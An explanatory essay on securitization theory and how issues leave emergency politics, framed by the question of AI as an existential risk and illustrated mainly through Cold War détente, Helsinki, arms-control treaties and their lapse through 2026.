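# How issues leave emergency politics, and what that implies for describing AI as an existential risk

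## What it means for an issue to enter or leave emergency politics

A government can treat an infectious disease as an emergency or as an ordinary part of public health. In an emergency, officials close off a district, confine the sick and publish only the figures they choose. Some years later, patients with the same disease may collect tablets from a clinic while the city council debates whether it can afford to open the clinic at weekends. The two approaches differ in who makes the decisions, under which rules, and whether anyone may object, though the disease may be just as severe.

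An issue enters emergency politics when a claim that survival is at stake overrides the usual rules, procedures and trade-offs, as when a government imposes quarantine by decree. It leaves when it moves into normal politics, where it competes with other issues for money, people can contest it in public, and ordinary law and budgets settle it, as when a disease is handled in clinics. Scholars have written far more about how issues enter emergency politics than about how they leave. How they leave now matters for artificial intelligence, which some of its own developers describe as a possible cause of human extinction. If governments handle AI as an emergency, older emergencies offer better evidence than AI does about what would let them stop, because some of those emergencies have had time to end.

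### How an issue becomes an emergency

The standard account comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars were arguing over whether "security" should extend beyond armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked instead what people do when they use the word. He drew on the idea from the philosophy of language that some utterances perform actions. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, is part of getting married. Wæver argued that an official who calls something a security problem similarly claims a special right to use whatever means will block it.

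Wæver called the process securitization. Someone presents an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and the people whose agreement is needed accept that claim. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the method starts with a speaker, usually a minister, a government or another influential elite. The speaker names a referent object, which is the threatened thing that has a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry or an ecosystem.

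The speaker then has to claim that the threat comes before everything else. Wæver reasons that a state that has lost its sovereignty can no longer decide anything about schools or taxes, so a threat to sovereignty outranks those issues, and nobody bargains over it as they do over a budget.

An attempt to move an issue into emergency politics is only what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move until an audience, such as a legislature, a public or a group of allied states, accepts it. Audience acceptance is the vaguest part of the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016), complain that the 1998 book asks only for "enough resonance" to make emergency steps legitimate, which gives researchers very little to measure. They cite Paul Roe's work on Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair won the vote in Parliament without winning over the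 public, and the invasion went ahead. An audience that can grant a formal mandate evidently counts for more than one that can only disapprove, and presumably the same holds when someone wants to withdraw the mandate.

Once the audience accepts, exceptional measures that people would not tolerate under the usual rules become permissible, such as secrecy, quarantine, detention without trial and rule by decree. The size of the danger does not determine which issues get this treatment. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments used terrorism to justify suspending civil rights and building large surveillance programmes.

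The Copenhagen School deliberately does not ask whether a threat is real. Setting that question aside would be evasive for someone deciding whether to support a quarantine, but it lets a historian trace what happened to a set of emergency powers without first settling how dangerous the threat was.

Wæver and Buzan (2020), in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, insist that "normal politics" means whatever counted as normal in a given society before the exception. The term is often misread as courteous debate in a liberal democracy, but a one-party state has normal politics too. An issue that leaves emergency politics in such a state returns to the local rules, which may be bad ones.

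### Why Wæver wanted "less security, more politics"

Wæver did not share the common assumption that security is good and that more of it is better. He defined security as a situation with a threat and a response to it, and insecurity as one with a threat and no response. People in both situations organise their affairs around the threat, and would presumably prefer that security not be an issue at all.

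Wæver developed the argument while studying Cold War détente, the easing of relations between the Soviet and Western blocs. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could call almost any demand for reform a danger to the state. Wæver wrote that pressing for change under those conditions was like playing a game in which the opponent could change the rules at any moment. Reformers therefore gained more from narrowing what governments could call "security" than from offering a better definition of the term, which is what he meant by his slogan "less security, more politics".

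Wæver also worried that the label "security" favours a particular kind of solution. Environmental campaigners wanted to use the word because it mobilises people, but Wæver collected reasons not to. Polluters mostly don't intend harm, so there is no hostile will to resist. The word also favours centralised state responses, which the analyst Richard Moss thought unsuited to most environmental problems, and it encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own contribution. Buzan saw more advantage in making producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs in their ordinary accounts than in giving the state powers modelled on war.

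Neither man opposed emergency measures in every case. Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) notes that the 1998 book accepts that a state facing an implacable aggressor may have no choice. But the book's default preference, its "optimal long-range option", was desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency handling and back into ordinary political bargaining.

### Why no announcement ends an emergency

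A recognisable kind of statement, such as "this threatens our survival", can move an issue into emergency politics, but no equivalent statement can move it out. Hansen (2012) explains why in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*. A minister who declares that something is no longer a threat is still talking about threats, so listeners will want to know how the minister can be sure, what would make it a threat again, and who is keeping watch. They go on judging the issue by how dangerous it is. Wæver had made the same point in 1995, arguing that people get beyond a security problem only by moving away from security terms.

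Talk still matters, because people argue about prices, rights or opening hours, but no single statement moves an issue out of emergency politics. In Hansen's account, people help turn an enemy into an ordinary counterpart by dealing with him as one. They don't first agree that he is harmless and then stop discussing him as an enemy.

Governments often end emergencies by revoking a proclamation, which causes the emergency powers to lapse. Ending the belief that survival is at stake is harder. Revoking the proclamation does not change that belief, and a government that can still appeal to it can soon issue another proclamation. Resecuritization is an issue's return to emergency politics after it has left.

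Secrecy and habit both make it harder for an issue to leave emergency politics. An emergency usually includes a right to withhold information, so, as Hansen observes, the public may be unable to mobilise against measures it would have opposed had it known the facts. After enough repetition, nobody needs to restate the case for an exceptional measure, so opponents have no obvious occasion to argue against it. The 1998 book calls such a securitization institutionalised. Institutionalisation is one source of lock-in, the state in which exceptional measures persist because institutions, interests or fears have formed around them.

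Issues can still leave emergency politics without a declaration. Bourbeau and Vuori's *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization* (2015) lists several ways, taken from de Wilde: somebody may solve the original problem, institutions may adapt to it, audiences may lose interest, or the thing that needed protecting may cease to exist. Scholars disagree about whether anyone can bring about an exit on purpose. Andreas Behnke has argued that issues can only fade, because explicitly discussing whether something is still a threat keeps the possibility of emergency open. Bourbeau and Vuori reply that case studies show political actors deliberately moving issues away from security. Both can be right, because Behnke's objection applies to announcing an exit, and much less to a politician quietly handing the matter to the finance ministry.

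### Hansen's four forms

Hansen reviewed the published case studies and found that scholars were using "desecuritization" for four different things. She treats the four as ideal types, and a real case may combine them.

In change through stabilization, the parties stop handling an issue in security terms while the larger conflict continues in the background. Cold War détente is the model. Each side accepts the other as legitimate, which leaves both with less excuse for emergency powers. But this acceptance helps prop up governments that may not deserve it, and the calm depends on both sides maintaining it. Hansen's more recent example is the Hungarian minorities in Central Europe. That issue had largely dropped out of view until Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, and by early 2011 tension with Slovakia had returned.

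Replacement means that one threat leaves the agenda as another arrives. Turkey, for example, stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as a security matter while northern Iraq was becoming one. Behnke thinks issues always leave emergency politics this way. He follows the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that a political community cannot exist without telling friends from enemies.

The Danish-German border is some evidence against him. It is also an example of rearticulation, in which a political settlement deals with the grievances behind the original fear. Wars over the border in 1848–50 and 1864 were followed by a referendum in 1920 and minority policies on each side. Today the border is arguably not even a political subject, and the minorities did not come to define themselves against new enemies. Most people would hope for issues to leave emergency politics this way, but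 later politicians can always revive a settled quarrel.

Silencing differs from the other exits because the issue disappears from security talk without reaching politics, and the people it concerns disappear with it. Megan MacKenzie studied Sierra Leone after its civil war, where reconstruction programmes treated male ex-fighters as a danger to the peace and funded their return to civilian life. The same programmes treated women who had fought as camp followers, domestic workers or sex slaves, and the women did not get that support. Silencing is an exit only in a very loose sense, but it shows that people can stop discussing an issue for reasons unrelated to its resolution.

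### Threats to humanity, and dangers managed as risks

Almost everything so far concerns states and nations. Buzan and Wæver had long expected most securitization to happen at that level, because states easily cast each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for a claim made on behalf of the whole world. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), they added the idea of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. The claim that AI could end the human species is of this kind, as were the rival claims of the Cold War, which absorbed local conflicts. Members can also leave such an arrangement. As Bourbeau and Vuori recount, China entered the Cold War in the Soviet camp, but by the 1960s Mao Zedong was presenting Soviet revisionism as a matter of life and death for the Chinese Communist Party.

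The problem with audiences gets worse at this scale. According to Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, Buzan and Wæver concede that the relevant audience is very hard and perhaps impossible to identify. This complicates exits, because if no identifiable body accepted a claim on humanity's behalf, none can withdraw that acceptance. The problem is less severe in practice, since particular governments hold the exceptional powers, and those governments have their own parliaments and courts.

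Some dangers are treated neither as emergencies nor quite as ordinary business. Several writers had suggested that risk was becoming the new security, with governments adopting exceptional measures against hypothetical dangers and then keeping them permanently. Corry argued in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) that securitization theory had not dealt with this properly, and proposed riskification as a separate concept. A threat directly causes harm, and people defend themselves against it. Risk, in Narottam Gaan's restatement, concerns the conditions that make harm possible, and people respond to it with long-term precaution. Riskification means treating a danger as a risk, where there is no enemy to defeat and the response is precaution and regulation.

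In the disease example from the opening, officials who see a threat hold an infected ship in the harbour. Officials who see a risk look at crowded housing, bad ventilation and limited laboratory capacity, and set up inspections and stockpiles that will run for decades. In normal politics, a council decides whether the inspections are worth more than a new school, and the losing side may try again after the next election. A precautionary rule that a legislature has passed and funded, and can repeal, fits both risk management and normal politics. A permanent body of experts whom nobody can overrule is outside emergency politics but is not part of normal politics.

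Dire language alone is weak evidence that an issue has entered emergency politics. In *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), Methmann and Rothe observe that people often discuss climate change in the language of apocalypse, but that this rarely leads to exceptional measures. The usual result is piecemeal, technical management. They attribute this to the way talk of apocalypse mixes the logic of security with the logic of risk.

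### Objections to the theory

The Copenhagen account focuses on what politicians say in public. Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans look instead at police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and their databases. They argue that security is largely made by routine, a view Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka set out at length. Professionals who share information and methods come to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous problem, and their technical systems are often in place before any minister frames the issue. Tugba Basaran adds that measures that look exceptional, such as waiting zones inside airports, often rest on ordinary statutes, in which case there is no legal exception to end.

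Hansen replies that either politicians approved such practices so many times that nobody now asks for approval, or they never approved them, in which case someone can expose the practice and force those responsible to defend it or cut it back. This is a persuasive account of where routines come from, but Hansen also concedes that a practice can outlast every speech that once justified it, which is what matters most for exits. Routines can still change. A review at E-International Relations of Andrew Neal's work on the British Parliament describes members who used to defer to the executive on security as "institutionalized common sense" and who have since begun to challenge it.

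Another objection is that the theory draws a sharp line between normal and emergency politics, when movement between them is gradual. Bourbeau and Vuori describe securitization as gradual and fluctuating, and say that empirical studies have trouble finding a definite end-point for it or for its reversal. An issue may be partly out of emergency politics for years and then return. This objection is hard to deny, but Floyd offers a partial solution. She counts a securitization as real when the relevant actor changes its behaviour and cites the threat as the reason, whatever any audience thought. The process is still gradual, but researchers can date these changes in behaviour and look for signs of their reversal, such as detainees being released, files being opened, or a special budget being folded into the general one.

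The most practically important objection is that leaving emergency politics may do harm. Floyd's own case is American environmental policy from 1993 to 2009. The Clinton administrations called the environment a security issue but did little about it, and she concludes that the government itself benefited most. The George W. Bush administrations then dropped the security language, and environmental issues nearly disappeared from their agenda. Public debate did not become livelier once the environment was no longer treated as a security issue. Claudia Aradau made a related argument that an issue may pass directly from emergency to management by risk experts, with no politics in between.

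Wæver and Buzan have accepted this, admitting that they had too simply equated leaving security with entering politics. They also say that their preference for leaving holds only in general, and that people in a concrete situation must weigh the urgency an emergency brings against the narrowed choice and silenced dissent that come with it. How to weigh these is an ethical question, as Nyman says of the wider debate in *What is the value of security?*, and a better definition will not answer it.

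Yugoslavia suggests the harm that can follow when an issue leaves emergency politics badly. After the Second World War, the subject of wartime atrocities by Serbian and Croatian forces was suppressed in public life for decades. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians drew on those atrocities to rally people through fear. Hansen says only that the long silence may have helped them, and she warns against imagining that old hatreds had simply been frozen in place.

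### Four questions for each case

The language used to describe an issue, the powers used to deal with it, the public debate about it and the danger itself can each change without the others, so no single test will show whether the issue has left emergency politics. Checking each one separately is safer.

- **Do people in authority still describe the issue as a matter of survival?** If they do, a return to exceptional measures needs little new argument. If they have stopped, that may reflect a settlement, boredom or a routine so established that nobody has to defend it.
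- **Are exceptional powers still in force?** The evidence is in statutes, budgets, secrecy rules and what officials do day to day. Powers that have migrated into ordinary law count as still in force if they permit what people would once have accepted only in an emergency.
- **Can people contest decisions in ordinary forums?** A legislature that can amend the policy, a court that can strike it down and a press that can get hold of the facts all count. An expert agency counts only so far as someone outside it can overrule it.
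- **What happened to the danger itself?** It may have gone, shrunk, stayed the same or grown.

Strictly speaking, an issue has left emergency politics when exceptional measures have ended and decisions have returned to normal politics, whether or not the danger has passed. A disease can keep killing people long after quarantine laws have lapsed, and an agency can keep its emergency powers after the disease it was founded to fight has nearly disappeared.

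## Cold War détente and arms control

The détente that prompted Wæver's theory began in the late 1960s. The danger did not shrink while relations improved. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing through the 1970s and reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Over the same years, governments on both sides stopped treating much trade, travel and diplomacy as questions of survival.

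Radio jamming is a rough measure of how far détente went. The Soviet government stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America in September 1973, resumed in August 1980 as strikes spread through Poland, and stopped again in 1987. It jammed Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that covered Soviet affairs for Soviet listeners, continuously until late 1988. So détente was partial even at its best, and its gains could be lost.

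### Stabilizing the status quo in order to change it

In the 1960s, Europe's political order looked fixed. Communist governments could block any change they disliked, with Soviet tanks as the last resort, and nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for outsiders to impose change. Wæver quotes the Bavarian conservative Franz Josef Strauss, who saw no possibility of change through war, revolution or civil war. Anyone who wanted change in the East therefore needed some consent from the people in power there.

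Eastern governments feared their own citizens at least as much as they feared invasion. They lacked an electoral mandate and regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as potentially destabilising, so their idea of security included economic ties and outside criticism. Western governments rested on elections, worried little about subversion at home, and thought of security in mostly military terms.

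West German policy had given them good excuses. Until 1969 the government in Bonn refused to recognise East Germany, claimed to speak for all Germans, and threatened to break off relations with most countries that did recognise it. Bonn had not accepted Poland's western border either. A Polish official who warned that West Germany wanted to undo the post-war settlement was exaggerating, but he could cite these policies as evidence.

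Egon Bahr, an adviser to Willy Brandt, proposed a different approach in 1963, which he called "change through rapprochement". Brandt, who became chancellor in 1969, described the aim as "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". The reasoning was that Western recognition would remove a real threat to the Eastern governments, which would then find it harder to justify treating a visitor or a letter as subversion and would permit more contact. Contact would slowly change what citizens expected and what officials thought they could tolerate.

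Brandt quickly took the first step with Ostpolitik ("eastern policy"). West Germany accepted Europe's existing borders, including Poland's, in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970. The two German states agreed in the Basic Treaty of 1972 to exchange permanent missions rather than embassies, because Bonn still would not describe East Germany as a foreign country. West Germans and West Berliners were soon making several million visits to the East each year.

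In West Germany, all this went through normal politics. The opposition tried to remove Brandt from office in April 1972 and fell two votes short, in part because the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had bribed at least one deputy. The state of Bavaria then challenged the Basic Treaty in the Constitutional Court, which upheld it in 1973. East Germans had no comparable way to contest their government's policy.

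The later steps in Brandt's reasoning held up less well. The East German leadership allowed more visits, but it also tried to protect its citizens from the visitors' influence. The increased contact gave it a new excuse for emergency measures after recognition had removed an earlier one. The Stasi grew from about 45,000 full-time staff in the early 1970s to about 91,000 by 1989.

### Helsinki and the argument over interference

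The Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 extended the bargain across Europe. Thirty-five states signed it, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe. The Soviet leadership wanted general acceptance of the post-war borders. Western governments, pushed especially by the smaller Western European states, wanted concessions for people living in the Eastern bloc.

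Diplomats sorted the topics into "baskets", and none of the commitments were legally binding. The first basket contained principles of conduct, among them the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention in internal affairs and respect for human rights. It also included a modest military measure, under which states would give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The second covered trade, science and the environment. In the third, governments promised to make it easier for families to reunite, for people to travel and marry across borders, and for journalists to work.

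The principles of non-intervention and human rights conflicted. Soviet diplomats argued that how a state treated its citizens was its own affair, so foreign criticism was interference and therefore a security matter. Western diplomats replied that the Soviet government had signed promises about that treatment. In Wæver's reading, the two sides were negotiating the boundary between security and politics, or how far Eastern governments were "permitted" to use extraordinary means against contact with the West. He borrows a formula from the German peace researcher Egbert Jahn, who saw the task as turning threats into challenges, which a government still dislikes but can deal with by ordinary means.

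Citizens also joined the argument. Soviet newspapers had printed the Final Act, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and others founded a group in Moscow to monitor whether their government was complying with it. Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Helsinki commitments in Charter 77, their human-rights declaration of January 1977. The authorities in both countries treated these efforts as dangers to the state. Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. The Moscow group dissolved itself in September 1982 because so few of its members were still free.

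Those arrests are strong evidence against the claim that Helsinki took dissent out of emergency politics, though the agreement did make repression more awkward. The signatories had agreed to hold review meetings, in Belgrade from 1977 and Madrid from 1980, where Soviet diplomats had to listen to accounts of named prisoners. They called this interference but kept attending because they also wanted what the agreement offered on borders and trade.

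Emigration is a better test of Brandt's logic because there are annual figures. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973. The US Congress then tied trade benefits to freer emigration. The Soviet government rejected the terms in January 1975 as interference, and emigration fell to about 13,000 that year. It rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when the Soviet government hoped for an arms treaty and better trade, and dropped below 1,000 in 1984, when relations were at their worst. These figures fit the idea that Eastern governments relaxed when they felt secure and clamped down under open pressure, but they also fit the idea that those governments let people go when they expected something in return.

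### What arms control added

Ostpolitik and Helsinki dealt with borders and people. Weapons needed separate negotiations, because no diplomatic formula would persuade either superpower to stop worrying about the other's missiles. Arms talks gave officials on both sides a regular way to address that worry.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow in May 1972. One of them, the SALT I Interim Agreement, froze long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. At sea, the limits were 710 launchers on 44 submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 submarines for the Soviet Union, and each side could reach its limit only by scrapping older launchers. The agreement achieved very little disarmament. It did not limit bombers or the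 number of warheads on each missile, and both sides went on fitting missiles with several warheads each.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defences against missiles. Each country could defend two sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Defences could add to the danger, because a state with good ones might hope to strike first and then shoot down whatever missiles its victim had left. Its rival would therefore build more missiles to get through. By giving up nationwide defences, each government accepted that the other could destroy it. This resembled Brandt's policy on borders, in that each side stopped threatening something vital to the other.

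Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would allow foreign inspectors on its soil in 1972. To check compliance, they relied on what the agreements called "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide what those could otherwise see. This was a stranger promise than it now sounds, because each military was agreeing to let its main enemy watch it.

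They also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, which met at least twice a year to deal with complaints in private. Soviet members asked about covers over American missile silos, which blocked the satellites' view, and the Americans later made the covers smaller. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted that they were behind schedule in dismantling old launchers, and they caught up within months. Had relations been worse, either matter could have become a public accusation of cheating. Instead, technical staff who knew their counterparts and expected to see them again handled each as routine commission business.

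Counting weapons also made the Soviet side less secretive. According to the American delegates, General Nikolai Ogarkov took one of them aside early in the talks and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know. By 1979, when the two governments signed the SALT II treaty, Soviet negotiators were handing over official figures for their forces.

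The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles, ballistic and cruise, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

Inspectors now checked the initial declarations in person, watched crews burn, blow up or crush the missiles, and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years each side could also demand short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Inspectors could give as little as 16 hours' warning before entering the country, and they named the site only after they arrived. American teams lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals and checked what left the gate, while Soviet teams did the same at a plant in Utah. A Special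 Verification Commission handled disputes.

Whether any of this amounts to normal politics is debatable. A small circle of specialists ran the talks, much of the information stayed secret, and the missiles that remained were as ready to fire as before. On the American side, though, ordinary institutions could overrule the specialists. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but between those votes it became clear that SALT II would not pass.

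### The relapse of 1979 to 1983

Hansen notes that resecuritization always remained possible because the larger conflict continued during détente. It happened quickly. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile, the SS-20, aimed at Western Europe, and on 12 December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside, restricted grain sales and led a boycott of the Moscow Olympics.

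Relations then worsened for four years. Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced research into missile defences that, if built, would contradict the logic of the ABM Treaty. That summer American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not permit one. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles as the first NATO missiles arrived.

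The commission had settled the dispute over silo covers, but it could not settle the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Soviet officials insisted for six years that the radar was for tracking satellites, until their foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The commission's routine discussions had worked when each side assumed the other mostly meant to comply. Once that assumption was gone, the American government took its accusations to the public.

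The relapse was less complete than the speeches suggest. SALT I had expired in 1977 and SALT II never came into force, yet both governments broadly kept to their limits until 1986. The Madrid review meeting closed eight days after the airliner went down, with an agreement to negotiate on military manoeuvres. Those talks led in 1986 to a right of on-site inspection that no signatory could refuse. In 1983 Strauss, who had fought Brandt's treaties, helped arrange a bank loan of a billion marks for East Germany. By then even the conservatives in Bonn regarded dealing with the East German government as ordinary business.

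### Gorbachev and the Murmansk Initiative

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and from 1987 Soviet behaviour changed on many fronts at once. His government stopped most of the jamming, released political prisoners and accepted foreign inspectors. Because he was changing the whole East-West conflict, it is hard to isolate what happened to any single issue, though it is easier in one region.

In October 1987, Gorbachev gave a speech in Murmansk proposing to turn the Arctic into a "zone of peace". Murmansk is on the Kola Peninsula in north-west Russia, which was home to the Soviet Northern Fleet and a large share of the country's missile submarines. His military proposals included a nuclear-free zone in Northern Europe and limits on naval activity. The civilian ones covered scientific research, shipping, resource development, environmental protection and indigenous affairs. Åtland (2008),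 in *Mikhail Gorbachev, the Murmansk Initiative, and the Desecuritization of Interstate Relations*, treats the speech as the start of the end of the Cold War in the region. According to Hansen, Åtland reads it as an attempt to take non-military issues off the Soviet security agenda and return them to normal politics.

Little came of the military part. Soviet leaders had proposed Arctic arms measures since the 1950s, and Western governments suspected that this proposal was another attempt to restrict NATO's navies while leaving Soviet bases alone. The civilian part did well. Arctic states founded a joint science committee in 1990, adopted an environmental strategy in 1991 and set up the Arctic Council in 1996.

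The submarines stayed, but countries began to cooperate on ordinary matters in the Arctic. Gorbachev achieved this by separating issues that the Soviet military had linked, so that ocean research no longer had to wait for naval disputes to be resolved. This separation depended on political goodwill, however. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members of the Arctic Council suspended their participation, and work with Russia has only partly resumed.

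### The failure of the security claim in 1989

Advocates of détente had expected Communist governments to relax their control gradually. Instead, the governments of Central and Eastern Europe collapsed within months in 1989, and Wæver admits that détente did not ultimately bring about the change. In the 1980s, he had written that the East-West conflict could be managed but not solved, and had advised Western governments against directly supporting opposition groups in the East.

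His explanation for 1989 focuses on party leaders. He argues that in earlier crises, a Communist party sacrificed its old leader and a new one called for the restoration of order. The inner circle rallied to the new leader because of his position, whether or not they found his call convincing, and the security forces then dealt with everyone else.

By 1989, years of economic failure had weakened this habit. In Wæver's account, when the final crisis came, no one wanted to issue the call or take the position from which to issue it. He describes this as a failed speech act. Someone who declares a threat to survival stakes the state's authority on being obeyed, so if nobody obeys, the state loses much more than the original argument.

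Events in two cities fit the account well. In Leipzig on 9 October, about 70,000 people marched past armed police and factory militias, and no senior official in Berlin was willing to order an attack. In Bucharest on 22 December, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu declared a state of emergency. The army changed sides the same morning, and he fled by helicopter from the roof of his headquarters.

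A simpler explanation for Leipzig is that Gorbachev had made it plain that Soviet troops would not help. That surely mattered, and Wæver gives it too little attention. But Ceaușescu had never relied on Soviet troops, and his declaration still failed. In Beijing that June, the Chinese leadership did give the order, and the army obeyed. The outcome also depended on whether officials were willing to use the means of repression they had.

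### Rival explanations

Economic decline is the obvious alternative explanation. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the military absorbed a huge share of output, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986. Hansen allows that the bankruptcy of the Soviet system may have driven Gorbachev to make moves that look voluntary in hindsight. Decline explains why he wanted a cheaper foreign policy, but not why he chose this one. North Korea suffered far worse in the 1990s, including a famine, and its leaders kept their emergency state. Wæver calls economic failure necessary but not sufficient, which seems about right.

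The INF Treaty is the best evidence for crediting Western pressure. In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, NATO deployed its own, and in 1987 Gorbachev accepted roughly what Reagan had asked for. He probably would not have given up the SS-20s without getting something in return. But the Soviet Union first responded to the NATO missiles by walking out of arms talks, and Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same pressure without yielding. Western pressure shaped the terms of the deal, but Soviet willingness to make one came later and had a different cause.

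Gorbachev faced the same economy and NATO missiles as Chernenko but acted differently, so his beliefs must be part of the explanation. His advisers drew on the idea of "common security", that neither side could be safe while the other felt threatened. An international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme had popularised the idea in 1982, and its members included both Bahr and Georgy Arbatov, who headed Moscow's main institute for the study of America. If these contacts influenced Gorbachev, détente contributed to the change in a way its designers had not emphasised. They hoped to give Eastern societies more room, but may have had more effect on a few hundred well-placed officials and scholars. Nobody can assign exact weights to these causes, because there is only one case to study.

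### Did détente prop up the regimes?

Wæver conceded in the 1980s that critics could call him "socially status quo oriented", because he wanted each side to respect the security interests of the other's rulers. The charge has substance. Western loans let Eastern governments postpone reform. West Germany paid East Germany to release more than 30,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989. The payments helped the prisoners but also gave the regime an income from imprisoning people. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt was visiting the East German leader, Erich Honecker, when Poland declared martial law, and he did not cut the visit short. Many Polish dissidents never forgave the West German Social Democrats for putting calm between governments ahead of Solidarity, the banned trade union.

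The defence of détente is that no better option existed while Soviet troops stood ready to intervene, as they had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Wæver also argues that détente softened the Eastern systems, which made a different kind of change possible later. This is plausible but hard to verify. The strongest evidence is that when officials needed a justification for repression in 1989, the old one, West German revenge, was barely convincing. Those who spent the 1970s and 1980s in prison suffered for this bargain and had no say in it.

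### The end of the treaties

For about a decade after 1989, détente seemed to have no purpose left. Hansen remarks that the concept would disappear if the conflict ever did, and that this is what happened. Arms control continued without it. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, attribute the dramatic cuts in Russian and American stockpiles since the Cold War to a series of agreements supported by both American parties. The world total is now about 12,000 warheads.

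The treaties began to end in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, after the American government accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspection rights under the INF Treaty had expired in 2001, and its commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016, so the routine that might have handled the accusation had largely stopped by the time it arose.

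Something similar happened to New START, the last remaining treaty, which came into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. The two militaries exchanged some 25,000 notifications about movements and changes in their forces and carried out more than 300 inspections. They paused the inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In 2022 Russia rejected American efforts to restart them, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. As NTI notes, the State Department detected no Russian breakout from the limits, but without inspections it could no longer confirm that Russia was complying with the warhead limit.

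New START expired on 5 February 2026. Binding limits on the two largest arsenals had lapsed before, in 1977 and 2009, and for years at a stretch the two governments kept to expired or unratified terms. PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire* (2026) makes the record sound more continuous than it was by describing the 2026 expiry as the first time in more than half a century without caps on these arsenals.

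Putin proposed doing the same again for a year, and President Donald Trump at first called it a good idea. But Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally replied. American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal, which the Pentagon put in the low 600s. China refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia had made cuts. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

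That leaves restraint dependent on each side's guess about the other, and the talks that might strengthen it have not begun. Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026) found no dialogue under way six months after the expiry. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Three weeks later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no preconditions for resuming them, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*Ryabkov*, 2026).

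Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the five main nuclear powers had also affirmed this statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The leaders set out no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

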